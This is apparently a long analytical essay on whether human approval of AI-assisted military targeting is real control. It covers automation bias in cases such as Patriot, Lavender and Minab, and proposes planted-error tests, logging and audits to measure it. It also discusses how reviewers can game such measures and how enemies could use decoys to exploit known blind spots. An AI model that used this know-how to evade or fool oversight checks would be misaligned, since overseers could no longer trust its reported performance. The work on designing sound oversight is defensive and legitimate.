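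The British defence ministry's 2004 accident summary explains how this happened to the Tornado. The Patriot's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the Tornado did not answer the electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft. The battery lacked some of its communications equipment, so the crew had a poor picture of the wider air traffic. They had about a minute to decide and believed the missile was heading for them. They had been trained to react quickly and to trust the system.

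The crew lacked time, but more time with the same screen might not have helped, because they had no independent source that could contradict the computer and their training had not prepared them for false alarms. They also had more reason to decide within a minute than the officer in the house case did. A real anti-radiation missile would have killed them if they had waited, whereas an officer can often postpone a strike on a house.

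The second case involved even less of a decision. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the battery was in automatic mode when an order came to ready its launchers, and it fired without an order to fire. The people involved had a means of control but did not understand clearly enough what the system would do in that mode.

These are the best-investigated cases of people deferring to an automated weapon, but two accidents are not enough to establish how often crews deferred wrongly. That would require knowing how many false alarms crews caught. The Patriot's software followed rules that engineers had written, so the accidents are better evidence of how people supervise machines than of the errors modern AI makes.

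People can cause just as much harm by rejecting a machine's correct output. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, replaced that output with their own wrong judgement. A rule that crews should distrust their computers would not have prevented this, although it might have saved the Tornado.

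### The dispute over Lavender

The Israeli army used a system called Lavender in Gaza to find suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In April 2024 the magazines +972 and Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. They said the army gave officers permission to adopt the list even though it had checked a sample and knew that about 10 percent of the names were errors. Before authorising a bombing, an officer might spend only 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

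The Israeli army denied this account, saying it did not use an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* similarly maintains that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force, though it lists automation bias among the challenges.

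If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, 3,700 people were wrongly included. At 20 seconds each, a single officer could have checked all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. By the sources' account, the officers lacked both time and relevant information. Checking that a target is a man can catch cases where his phone has passed to his wife, but it cannot establish whether he is a fighter, a policeman or someone with a similar name.

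Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. They rely on later reporting by the Washington Post to argue that the use of Lavender reflected confidence levels that human commanders had accepted. This would change who was in control, but it would not settle whether that control was adequate. Commanders who choose a confidence threshold decide how many mistakes to tolerate, but somebody still has to judge whether a particular man is a fighter before an attack. A man wrongly on the list faces the same harm whether an officer hurried or a commander had accepted the risk in advance.

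The public evidence is not enough to show which of these accounts is correct. The six sources were anonymous and may have seen only part of the process. The army has an interest in denying their claims and has not published records that could refute them, such as how long officers spent on each name, what they looked at and how many names they rejected. The army also did not necessarily attack everyone on the list.

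Israeli personnel were reluctant to trust software in the *Black Box Warfare* experiment but reportedly approved its proposals within seconds in Gaza. One of Schneier's readers suggested that the participants may have behaved differently because researchers were watching. The army's reported permission to adopt the list may also explain the difference. Kahn and colleagues point out that if soldiers follow procedures that require more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior decisions, not an individual's automation bias. Soldiers who would hesitate over a single strike in an experiment might still approve hundreds if their commanders had already told them that the list was good enough.

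### AI-assisted targeting in 2026

The American campaign against Iran is the best-documented case of 2026, but most of the public information is about speed and volume. Kahn and colleagues describe an earlier result from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, where twenty people using Maven could match the performance of a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000.

This reduction in staff is probably a gain in efficiency, as it is usually presented, but some of those 2,000 people read reports, compared sources and could have noticed that something was wrong. Kahn and colleagues don't compare the errors that the two arrangements produced, so we can't tell whether the smaller team exercised better or worse judgement.

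Of these cases, the strike on the school in Minab caused the clearest harm, but its connection to AI is the least clear. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who thinks the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The developer is an outsider, and this interpretation is not evidence of what happened inside the American command. If commanders did bypass warnings about outdated intelligence, as reported, then somebody knew about the problem but the decision did not change, so more explanation on a screen might not have helped.

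So far, nobody outside the military can say how long anyone looked at the Minab target, what the software displayed, or whether an officer had refused other targets that day. The known facts are therefore consistent with automation bias, ordinary negligence, or a procedure that worked as designed on bad data.

An older US campaign in Somalia provides a little more evidence about results. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, analysed early AI-supported targeting there. Civilian harm increased when the US military introduced AI, and the analysis found no evidence that AI had reduced it. The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), also reports no evidence of more accurate targeting.

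The timing does not prove that AI caused the increase. Project Maven began in 2017, the same year the Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia, and looser rules could have led to more deaths even without new software. The finding is more useful for answering the claim that AI made those strikes safer. A rise in deaths does not show what the people who approved the strikes knew or how long they had to decide, so it cannot be used to identify which condition of agency was missing.

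### What improves people's judgement

Knowing more about AI seems to help people use its advice well, at least in the aircraft experiments. Horowitz and Kahn looked at participants who had done badly in practice and so had the most to gain from advice. Only about half of the switches made by those with little background in AI corrected a mistake, while the rest replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Among those with the most background, nearly 70 percent were corrections. The share of switches that are corrections measures control better than the overall rate of switching, because it separates good reliance from bad.

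The West Point results are consistent with this. But neither study randomly assigned people to training, so people who learn about AI may be more careful to begin with. If the curve that Horowitz and Kahn found reflects the effects of learning, a short introductory course might even do harm. It would take people from knowing nothing about AI to knowing a little, the level at which they relied on it most.

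The effect of a warning seems to depend on what else people can see. Volunteers in the drone simulations followed the robot's advice despite its warning that it was fallible, whereas the Australian trainees disregarded all the labels after hearing that some could be wrong. In both experiments people treated the advice much the same whether it was right or wrong, although the volunteers were somewhat less likely to change an answer that was correct. A warning would be more useful to an officer if it described when the software fails, for instance that it often mistakes walled family homes for enemy positions.

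The Israeli study suggests that explanations can help people decide when to rely on a system, but a review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that simplistic or mentally demanding ones can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs got people to engage critically with the output and verify it independently. A button that opens the raw video would therefore probably help the officer more than a paragraph on why the software chose the house.

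Holbrook and colleagues propose making people think before they see the AI's answer, or showing the answer only on request. In an earlier experiment, such measures reduced overtrust in AI advice about planning healthy meals. It is unknown whether they work for targeting. They also take time, which would reduce the benefit to an armed force that uses the software to save time.

Because their cadets shifted back and forth as the advice changed, Tossell and colleagues recommend that systems present competing values together. An officer would then see the dangers to both the patrol and the family on the same screen, instead of a recommendation based on one of them.

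More accurate software can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Checking a system that has been right 200 times feels like a waste of effort. More accurate targeting software would make fewer errors, but officers may miss a larger share of them. Total harm could still fall, though the approval step would contribute less to that result than its place in the procedure suggests.

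### Where laboratory and field agree

People resist bad advice much better when they have their own evidence. The Australian trainees watched the stranger on film and the West Point cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, and both groups mostly kept to their own judgement. In the drone simulations the evidence had disappeared, and most people deferred to the advice. The Patriot crew had only a symbol on a screen, and Lavender's users, if their account is true, had little besides a name and a voice or a face. In these last three cases, people could not have caught the machine's error by studying the information they had more carefully.

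Uncertainty has a similar effect. In the first drone experiment, volunteers who kept their answer had started with an average confidence of 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who changed it. A human check is therefore likely to be weakest on difficult targets, where armies most need it.

These laboratory experiments are a poor guide to how people decide when they have many targets to judge. Participants made ten or twelve decisions, whereas an operator might make hundreds in a shift. Shereshevsky illustrates the difference in volume with a human-led process that finds a hundred targets in a year and an AI system that produces fifty in a day. An officer who judges the first target well may not judge the fortieth as well, and the experiments were too short to test this.

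These experiments also left out the influence of an organisation. Nobody ordered the participants to trust the software, counted how many strikes they approved or asked them to justify a refusal. In the field, the Patriot's default settings, the reported permission to adopt Lavender's list and the bypassed warnings before Minab all came from the organisation around the decision-maker. A soldier who is sceptical of AI when tested alone may behave differently within an organisation. Kahn and colleagues suggest using experiments with teams to test how an organisation's instructions affect people's reliance on AI.

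## How to check that human control is real

An inspector can check most of the conditions for agency from records, though they cannot observe judgement directly. Targeting software can record when a proposal appeared, what the officer opened before deciding, and what happened after a refusal. These records can be good evidence that control was missing. If an officer approved forty houses in forty minutes without opening the video, the video played no part in those decisions. The records are much weaker evidence that control was real, since an officer can spend ten minutes on a house and still believe whatever the screen shows. To establish that control was real, someone has to know which proposals were wrong and count how many of them the officer stopped.

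### What an inspector could observe

| Condition | What to record | How the record can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Seconds from proposal to decision, and how many proposals were waiting | An officer who has watched the house all morning needs less time |
| Information | Which sources the officer opened, and whether any came from outside the software | Two reports may rest on the same phone record |
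| Mental capacity | Hours on shift, decisions already made, errors caught early and late in the shift | A rested officer may still not know what the score means |
| Freedom to refuse | Refusals, and what then happened to the strike and to the officer | Few refusals may simply mean few bad proposals |
| Effect on the outcome | Share of known errors caught, and share of correct proposals refused | Somebody has to know the right answer |

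An average review time can hide rushed reviews. An officer who spends ten minutes on half of the proposals and 20 seconds on the rest averages more than five minutes per proposal, even though half of them got almost no scrutiny. An inspector should therefore ask for the shortest times as well as the average.

Counting sources is no more reliable. Suppose the software listed a house because of a phone signal, and an analyst's report that seems to confirm the listing relies on the same signal. The officer then has one source that looks like two, and an inspector will discover this only by tracing the listing and the report back to their origin.

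Inspectors need to check what happens after an officer refuses a strike. Suppose officers in a unit refuse 50 strikes in a month, and 45 of them go ahead within the hour because another officer approved them on the same evidence. The officers who refused had the formal power to do so, but it had almost no effect on which strikes went ahead. An inspector could also compare the later appraisals and postings of officers who refuse often with those of officers who rarely do. That comparison might take a year or more, but it matters because officers who see colleagues penalised for refusing may become less willing to refuse.

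### Why approval rates are a poor measure

The share of recommendations that officers approve is the easiest figure to collect, but it is very weak evidence of whether their control is real. In an invented case, software makes 1,000 recommendations, and 100 of them are wrong. Two teams of officers each wrongly reject 5 percent of the 900 correct ones, but one team catches 30 percent of the errors and the other catches 80 percent.

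| | Team that catches 30% | Team that catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 30 | 80 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 45 | 45 |
| Total approved | 925 | 875 |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 70 | 20 |

The better team prevents 50 wrongful approvals, but its approval rate is only five percentage points lower (87.5 percent against 92.5 percent). Someone who saw only these rates could easily attribute the difference to a difficult week.

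The approval rate can even be misleading. Reviewers who rejected one recommendation in eight at random, without looking at any, would approve 875, the same number as the careful team. On average, they would let through 87 or 88 of the errors, more than four times as many as that team.

Testers get around this problem by planting recommendations they know to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers stop. Airports already do something similar, using software that adds images of weapons to scans of real bags and records whether the screener reacts.

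A fairly small test can expose nominal control, where officers approve almost anything, but ranking competent units takes far more data. If the pass mark is twelve out of twenty planted errors, an officer who normally catches 80 percent will fail about one time in a hundred, and an officer who normally catches 30 percent will pass even less often. To reliably distinguish a team that catches 70 percent from one that catches 80, testers would need nearly 300 planted errors for each team.

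Testers must also count the correct proposals that officers refuse, because an officer who refuses everything catches every planted error but leaves the patrol outside the house without help. The planted errors must resemble mistakes the software really makes. Anyone would reject a house in the middle of a lake, but a walled family home that looks like a fighting position is a fair test.

Planting errors in live operations is risky. A planted error that an officer approves must never reach a weapon, and officers should not spend time on one while real soldiers wait for a decision. Most of this testing should be done in exercises, or in replays of old cases where investigators have since established who was in the building.

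Careful checking requires more officers. At 20 seconds each, the time reported for Lavender, one officer could review 1,000 recommendations in under six hours. At ten minutes each, the work would take about 167 hours, or one ten-hour shift for 17 officers. If the extra time raised the catch rate from 30 to 80 percent, preventing each wrongful approval would take a little over three hours of an officer's work, which would be well worth spending to save a family's lives. But extra time with the same screen might achieve nothing, as the Patriot case suggests, so testers should run the same planted errors at several speeds and measure whether officers catch more of them when given more time.

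### Checks before a system enters service

Additional Protocol I already provides one formal check by requiring a legal review of new weapons. Lawyers and engineers can review a shell by studying the shell itself, but with targeting software, the officer using it also affects who gets hit. Reviewers therefore can't establish that human control is real if they simply assume that the officer will check the software's output competently.

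Marijan (2025), in *Trust by Design?*, proposes updating these reviews to ensure specifically that an AI-based weapon's design and testing allow effective human control. A reviewer could then ask for the results of a planted-error test and clear the system only for the workload at which officers passed. If they passed with ten minutes per house, the clearance would cover at most 60 houses per officer in a ten-hour shift. The review would still be limited as a check on operators, because states review their own weapons and may skip the review if they think the duty does not cover targeting software.

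Most of the evidence would have to come from testing. The AutoPractices Project compiled its toolkit from surveys, interviews and workshops with 49 people in technical, military, legal and political fields. These participants wanted testers to examine the interface as well as the model, including "how well human users can understand and interact with it". Testers should verify that the intended users have all the information they need to make a lawful decision, and should involve lawyers, ethicists and operators. The toolkit also recommends independent audits. A government that buys a system should run its own tests rather than rely on results from the vendor or even an ally.

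Marijan's main proposal for protecting agency is a "human agency impact assessment" for any AI that influences the use of force. It would be similar to Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a risk questionnaire required under a 2019 directive on automated decisions in government. Marijan's assessment would start with how the work is designed. It could map how tasks divide between people and software, how heavy the operator's workload is, how the system fails, how its use might escalate a conflict, and who has explicit authority to intervene or abort.

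This would fill a gap in the British approach to human-centricity, which calls for an assessment of effects on people but treats control separately. It would also reveal a one-minute limit that nobody had chosen, because someone would have to write down the number of proposals and officers. But a team can truthfully answer on a questionnaire that the officer has authority to abort, without finding out whether officers ever do. The assessment would be more useful if it had to include predictions that testers could compare with their results, such as the share of errors that officers will catch at the planned workload.

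The people who plan for and use autonomous weapons need testing as well as the system. Deveraux's framework includes certifying them, and a planted-error test would make the certificate evidence that they can catch the software's mistakes. The certificate should lapse when an update changes those mistakes, because an officer who has learned to catch errors about walled homes may not notice that the new version confuses funerals with armed gatherings.

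### What Britain requires

Britain's published rules show how far one armed force has got with checks of this kind. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive also called JSP 936, sets out how staff are to put the ministry's five ethical principles into practice. It uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommended good practice.

Several of the compulsory parts would help an inspector. For every agreed context of use, teams must state where people are involved and who is ultimately responsible. They must analyse how functions are divided between people and AI, partly to supply evidence for legal reviews. They must also involve users in testing, including after software updates. If a system behaves outside acceptable bounds in operation, they must take it out of use until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it.

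The provisions closest to the officer's minute are mostly recommendations. When AI advises an operator, teams "should" identify other sources of information and where these come from, so that they can judge how much influence the AI has. When AI supports important or risky decisions, a subject expert "should" make additional checks on its output. Large or ethically significant projects "should" have independent ethics assurance. The directive sets no minimum time for a decision and does not call for measuring how many errors officers catch. It does require teams to write acceptance criteria for human factors, and these could include a catch rate without any change to the rules.

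The Ministry of Defence's method of rating ethical risk may also lead teams to assume that an officer's approval works. The rating is based on residual risk, meaning the risk that remains if the safeguards are "in place and working as intended", and a team may list the officer's approval as one of those safeguards. In the invented example, a team that expected officers to catch 80 percent of errors would predict 20 wrongful approvals, but there would be 70 if officers caught only 30 percent. Because the rating determines who must approve a project, up to ministers in exceptional cases, a project that should have gone to a minister might then be approved at a much lower level.

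Teams must repeat the assessment when a project changes materially. *How often are ethical risk assessments required?*, part of the training tool made with Dstl, gives examples such as a move from office use to operations, or an update that lets the system keep learning. A large cut in the number of reviewers should also count, even if the software stays the same, because it can reduce the time spent reviewing each house from ten minutes to one.

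Training and qualifications were at an early stage when the directive came out. The directive calls for training on unusual cases that put the human-machine team under stress, and these cases are well suited to a planted-error test. But the ministry had not set competency profiles for any AI-specific role, so an examiner would have had no standard to apply. The cover note describes the directive as an "ideal end state" and instructs teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how they will comply.

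### What the 2025 report found

Under the directive, 17 parts of British defence, from the Army to the nuclear weapons company AWE, appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Each organisation must produce an annual statement of ethical assurance based on auditable evidence. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises the statements and describes the work as at "a formative stage". Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The biggest challenge across all the statements was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people.

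That shortage affects the people who check systems as well as those who develop them. It should have been foreseen, since the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record that the panel was told "Responsible AI is not free" and that budgets had to allow for training and technical assurance.

The senior officers make sure that processes and escalation routes exist, but they do not inspect human control or test or certify systems, and local managers handle most risks. In the public summary, the Ministry of Defence concludes that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity, but the summary contains no figures for decision times, refusals or errors caught. Britain has been creating posts whose holders could check whether human control is real, but it has not published the results of any such check.

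An inspector would also need to know where AI is used. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reports that a freedom of information request found no central record of this use, and that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. This does not necessarily breach the directive, which requires products made with AI to carry a statement saying so but exempts common office tools where the risk is low. The same gap would be more serious in targeting than in policy papers, because nobody could identify the AI-assisted targeting decisions for review.

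### Checks during and after use

A test before deployment becomes less informative as the software, the staff and the war change. The AutoPractices Project therefore recommends logging the targeting process and collecting information during use, much as an aircraft's black box does. The record should include events as the people involved saw them, as well as technical data. In the case of the house, investigators would want to know what appeared on the officer's screen, in what order, and which warnings took two clicks to open. Afterwards, a panel of military, legal, political and technical experts would compare the results with the original risk assessment and decide whether to keep, pause, update or retire the system.

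The toolkit also lists ways to intervene, such as slowing the pace or having several operators review a decision. How much extra reviewers help depends on how independent they are. If two officers each catch 30 percent of errors independently and either can stop a strike, together they catch 51 percent. If each also wrongly rejects 5 percent of correct proposals, together they reject nearly 10 percent. But if both look at the same screen, or the second officer knows that the first has approved, they will tend to miss the same errors and the gain may largely disappear. The toolkit's recommendations reflect what its 49 contributors considered good practice. It does not include experiments showing how much each one improves decisions.

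*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a Control Quality Score that would continuously measure how well people control a group of military AI agents during a mission. The agents would face tighter restrictions as the score fell. Sahoo illustrates the score with an imagined surveillance mission, and it has not yet been tested. Its appeal is that it could show control weakening during a shift, whereas a certificate records only how an officer did on the day of the test.

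Ordinary incident reporting may be easier to introduce. The Ministry of Defence favours having responsible AI officers in individual units, modelled on safety programmes, so that personnel could report incidents to them. This would pick up near misses, such as a strike that an officer cancelled because the patrol saw a child. Such cases are valuable because they reveal both a software error and a human check that worked.

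### Who can check in secret

Outsiders can see almost none of this. The campaign group Drone Wars UK, quoted in Computer Weekly, considers the British ministry's claims about AI weapons "vague to the point of meaninglessness" and thinks it impossible to know how the ministry's policy on human involvement will work in practice. Besides secrecy, *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026) raises concerns about reliance on private contractors. A contract can keep test results even from the officials who need them.

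Some of the secrecy has a good reason. If an enemy learned that officers miss most errors of a certain kind, it could use decoys to cause those errors and draw strikes onto civilians. This is a reason to limit who sees the detailed results, but it does not justify having no inspection. Inspectors with security clearance could see everything, a parliamentary committee could see how often officers catch errors, and the public could at least learn how many tests took place and whether any system failed.

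National auditors already work in roughly this way. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) investigates government departments for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, examined how the Pentagon oversees responsible AI across a department that had reported 378 uses of AI by February. It found problems with collaboration and staffing, and recommended that the chief digital and AI officer define roles and a meeting schedule for the forum that is supposed to resolve such issues. Although these findings concern management and do not reveal whether officers catch errors, they show that an outside body can gain access to a defence ministry and publish criticism of it. An auditor with that access could ask for planted-error results next time, which would be especially useful while legislators such as Mike Rogers are not looking for such detail themselves.

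Marijan suggests that states voluntarily report each year on their military AI, including incidents and near misses, perhaps through a UN registry. More openness about decision speeds and operator training would also help others interpret reports like those about Lavender. Marijan expects that as more states join, pressure will grow on those that stay out. But falling support for the summit texts gives little reason to count on this, at least among the states that use these systems most.

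### When people work to the measure

Officers and their commanders will adapt to whatever an inspector counts. If the rule is ten minutes per house, an officer can leave the screen open and do something else. If the rule is one independent source, the officer can click on the video without watching it, and the log will still show that the rule was met. A quota of refusals would be worse, because officers could meet it by refusing strikes that hardly anyone wanted.

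Contributors to the AutoPractices toolkit saw the same danger in testing. They warned that staff may simply follow legal and ethical checklists that serve to get a project delivered, and called instead for precise metrics in varied scenarios. Precision alone will not prevent gaming, since a time limit is precise and can still be gamed. It helps more to combine measures that are hard to satisfy together without judging each proposal. Refusing every proposal raises the catch rate but also the number of correct proposals refused, and approving every proposal lowers both. An officer can do well on both measures only by telling correct proposals from wrong ones.

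Planted errors can still fail as a test if officers learn what the fakes look like or a commander hears when the test is due. A separate team should choose the errors from mistakes the software has made and replace them often. The team should not report to the person whose project depends on the result.

The organisation's other performance measures matter too. According to GAO, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy puts speed first and calls for metrics of how new AI capabilities affect the mission. In a letter in the British Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), the Defence Secretary and senior leaders urged personnel to adopt AI faster than the country's adversaries. Neither document rules out careful checks, but an officer whose commander receives a daily count of strikes and an annual figure for errors caught will know that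 the strike count matters more.

### From exercises to combat

Human control that works in an exercise may fail in war. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight that would last twenty-seven. An afternoon test cannot reproduce those conditions, and an exercise can only imitate the fear for the patrol, grief and anger that an officer in a distant command post also faces.

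The workload changes as well. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* quotes a Bloomberg investigation of the strike on the school in Iran. In earlier conflicts, staff had spent weeks or months matching sites from a library of potential targets. This time they had more than a thousand potential targets to reassess and approve, and they finished in days. Even if there were enough staff to check each target properly, a test at the slower peacetime pace would have been a poor guide to how well they could do it at this speed.

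Harsher tests are part of the answer. Testers can put the planted errors at the end of a long night shift, cut the radio link to the patrol, and double the number of proposals without warning. Failing a mild test is still informative, even when passing one is not, because an officer who misses most errors in a quiet room is unlikely to do better under fire.

Armed forces can also define the conditions under which a test result holds. For the AI, the British directive requires teams to specify the environment in which they have shown that it performs acceptably, analyse any differences between the test system and the final one, and monitor whether operations stay within the limits. The same approach would work for the officers. If they passed the test while reviewing 60 houses a shift, and wartime logs show them reviewing 400, the result no longer applies. A commander would then have to add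 staff, slow the software down or accept openly that nobody knows whether the approvals mean anything. Armed forces can make this check by counting reviews per shift, without estimating how many errors officers catch in combat.

Estimating that number is harder but possible. After a period of fighting, a separate team could take a random sample of approved strikes and judge them again with more time and better evidence. In the invented example, about eight of 100 sampled approvals would be wrong if they came from the weaker team, and about two if they came from the better one. The reviewers should also sample refusals, in case officers left patrols in danger for no good reason. The review depends on somebody finding out who was in the buildings. Overton complains that Britain's ministry does not record civilian harm. A ministry without those records would have no way to tell the weaker team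 from the better one.

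## What affected people lose

An armed force can review a strike without speaking to the survivors, who may have lost relatives, limbs or a home. People can also lose agency, even if no strike takes place.

A family whose house is spared because an officer refuses to strike it has still lost something if software listed their home as an enemy position, they had no way to correct the mistake, and they have stopped inviting relatives because a drone circles over the street. An assessment that counts only deaths, injuries and damage would record no harm to them. By contrast, a soldier who volunteers and dies in battle may have acted freely until then.

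Death also ends a person's agency, so every fatal strike causes both losses. They are still worth separating because they have different remedies. More accurate software would put fewer families on the list by mistake, but it would not give the families still on it any way to object.

### On a list without knowing it

In 2015 The Intercept published a leaked US National Security Agency presentation about SKYNET, a program that searched Pakistani phone records for people who moved and made calls like terrorist couriers. The people it picked out included Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Zaidan interviewed militant leaders for his job, which may explain why his records resembled a courier's. He denied belonging to any militant group.

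Zaidan learned of his classification only because of the leak. He sued the US government in 2017. A judge dismissed his claim the next year, ruling that being on a list of suspected terrorists did not make it plausible that he was also on a kill list. Bilal Abdul Kareem, another journalist, sued with him after surviving what he said were five aerial attempts on his life in Syria. An appeals court ended Kareem's case in 2021, finding that he had not plausibly connected the attacks to the United States. No court decided whether the government had classified either man wrongly.

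Some of this secrecy is unavoidable, since an army cannot ask suspected fighters to check the information it holds on them. But it leaves a wrongly listed person with less recourse than a loan applicant rejected by a bank's software, who in the European Union can ask for a human to review the decision. An armed force could appoint someone with access to the secret file to argue the listed person's side, as special advocates do in some British terrorism cases. This might correct mistakes, though the listed person would still have no say.

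### No chance to surrender or explain

The law of war forbids attacks on anyone who clearly shows an intention to surrender. The rule protects people only if the attacker notices the signal and responds to it. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island surrendered to a small American drone, whose operators saw them on video. In 2007 two men in Iraq tried to surrender to an American Apache helicopter. According to military logs that WikiLeaks published, the crew consulted a lawyer, who advised that people cannot surrender to an aircraft, and the crew then killed them.

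AI played no part in either case. The soldiers could surrender to a machine because people were watching through it. The two men died even though people were in full control. Nobody can surrender to an autonomous weapon that is out of radio contact unless its designers have given it a reliable way to recognise surrender. ICRC's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), an essay by an African humanitarian, describes the targets of the reported autonomous drone attack in Libya in 2020 as retreating fighters. The law permits attacks on retreating fighters, but if the report is right, any who wanted to surrender could not have signalled this to a person.

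Civilians mostly need a chance to explain who they are. In November 2023 Israeli soldiers detained the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha at a checkpoint in Gaza after facial recognition software had matched him to a list of wanted people, the New York Times reported. He said that soldiers beat him during questioning. They released him two days later and told him it had been a mistake. He had a chance to explain who he was because the match led to an arrest rather than an air strike.

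A warning before an attack restores some agency. If the attacker tells a family to leave within ten minutes, they can decide what to do, unless a grandmother cannot walk or the road outside is under fire. Fighters in the house can leave too, which is one reason attackers may decide that circumstances do not permit a warning.

### Living so as not to look suspicious

*Living Under Drones* (2012), by law clinics at Stanford and New York University, is the best-known study of life under drones. Over nine months, the researchers conducted more than 130 interviews about American drone strikes in north-west Pakistan, including 69 with people who had direct experience of strikes or surveillance. Interviewees described drones hovering overhead day and night. Some people avoided funerals and the councils that settle local disputes because a group might be mistaken for militants. Some parents kept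 their children home from school.

The study cannot establish how common these changes were. Reprieve, a charity that campaigns against drone strikes, asked for the research, and a Pakistani legal charity that represents victims helped to arrange interviews, so the sample probably overrepresented people with the worst experiences. The interviewees had reason to be cautious, however, since an American strike had hit a funeral in 2009.

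Human Rights Watch's *Hunted From Above* (2025) draws on 36 interviews and 83 videos to describe a more extreme case in the Ukrainian city of Kherson. Russian operators used small camera drones to chase and attack civilians who were on foot, on bicycles or in cars. Residents became afraid to leave their homes.

People flew the drones in both places, so these studies are mainly evidence about remote warfare. In Pakistan, software may have helped choose whom to watch, as SKYNET suggests, but the interviewees could not have known that and would have been afraid anyway. In Kherson, the operators could see exactly whom they were attacking.

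Research on automated surveillance deals more directly with AI but less directly with air strikes. Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) examined facial recognition in Hebron and East Jerusalem through field visits, interviews with residents and testimony from soldiers. In parts of East Jerusalem, its researchers found one or two cameras every five metres. Residents described constant anxiety and said the cameras discouraged protest and social life. But soldiers and checkpoints discourage these things too, and the interviews cannot show how much of the effect came from the cameras.

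A before-and-after comparison handles that problem better, although the best-known one is not about war. Jonathon Penney (2016) studied 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects and found that their traffic fell by at least a fifth after newspapers revealed mass American internet surveillance in June 2013. If people change what they read to avoid official suspicion, they could plausibly change much more of what they do to avoid a missile strike.

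AI could make this worse in a way that none of these studies tests. People under a drone can guess what a human analyst would find suspicious, such as a group of armed men, but not what a trained model has learned to associate with fighters. The armed force may not know either. A man who avoids funerals could still be at risk because he has changed his phone number twice for innocent reasons, with no idea that this counts against him.

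### No one to hold to account

After a strike, relatives may want to know who was responsible and why it happened. They may face a responsibility gap even if they can identify the commander whose order led to a death. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) points out that causing harm is not enough for criminal responsibility, which also requires intent, knowledge or recklessness.

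Victims' relatives may not know which country's aircraft fired, and they almost certainly don't know whether software proposed the target. Secrecy alone can leave them with nobody to question, even if an officer studied the target for two hours and would be fully answerable under the law.

### What combatants lose

A uniformed soldier loses little by being classified as a combatant, because the uniform already marks the soldier as a lawful target, and the soldier knows this. Hiding from drones is also part of a soldier's work, and an enemy does nothing wrong by forcing soldiers to stay under cover.

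Losing the chance to surrender is much more serious for combatants. A fighter who is still able to fight can regain protection only by surrendering or falling into enemy hands. If a weapon cannot recognise surrender, that fighter loses the one choice that could save their life.

Members of armed groups who wear no uniform fall between civilians and uniformed soldiers. A group's medic, or a man who left the group last year, may be on a target list without knowing it and, like a civilian, would need a way to correct the mistake.

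Fighters also have a claim to accountability in some cases. Their relatives have no legal complaint about a lawful death in battle, but they do if the fighter was killed after surrendering. American casualty figures would not show such a death, because the Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* defines a civilian casualty as the death or physical injury of a protected civilian. This definition also excludes the fear and disruption that people in Pakistan described.

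### The dignity argument

Some lawyers and philosophers believe that an autonomous weapon wrongs the person it kills even if that person is a lawful target. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer and former UN investigator of unlawful killings, was among the most influential. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), he argues that the rights to life and dignity rule out full autonomy even if machines aim better than people. The philosopher Peter Asaro had reached a similar conclusion in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) by comparing a decision to kill with a trial, which requires a human being to judge the particular case.

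Their reasoning differs in detail, but a common version has these steps:

1. Every person, including an enemy fighter, has a dignity that forbids others to treat them as a mere object.
2. Killing a person treats them as a mere object unless a human being considers the reasons for and against taking that life and accepts responsibility for the decision.
3. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon approves a general description of targets and does not consider the individuals it will kill.
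4. The weapon cannot consider them either, because it does not understand what it means to take a life.
5. An autonomous weapon therefore violates the dignity of the people it kills, even if it makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

Step 4 does not depend on AI being crude. A current language model could write a competent list of reasons for and against a strike, but the claim is that nothing is at stake for the model when it does so, and that it cannot answer for the result. Defenders also argue that the victim loses the hope of mercy, which a person facing a soldier can have even if the soldier is legally entitled to shoot.

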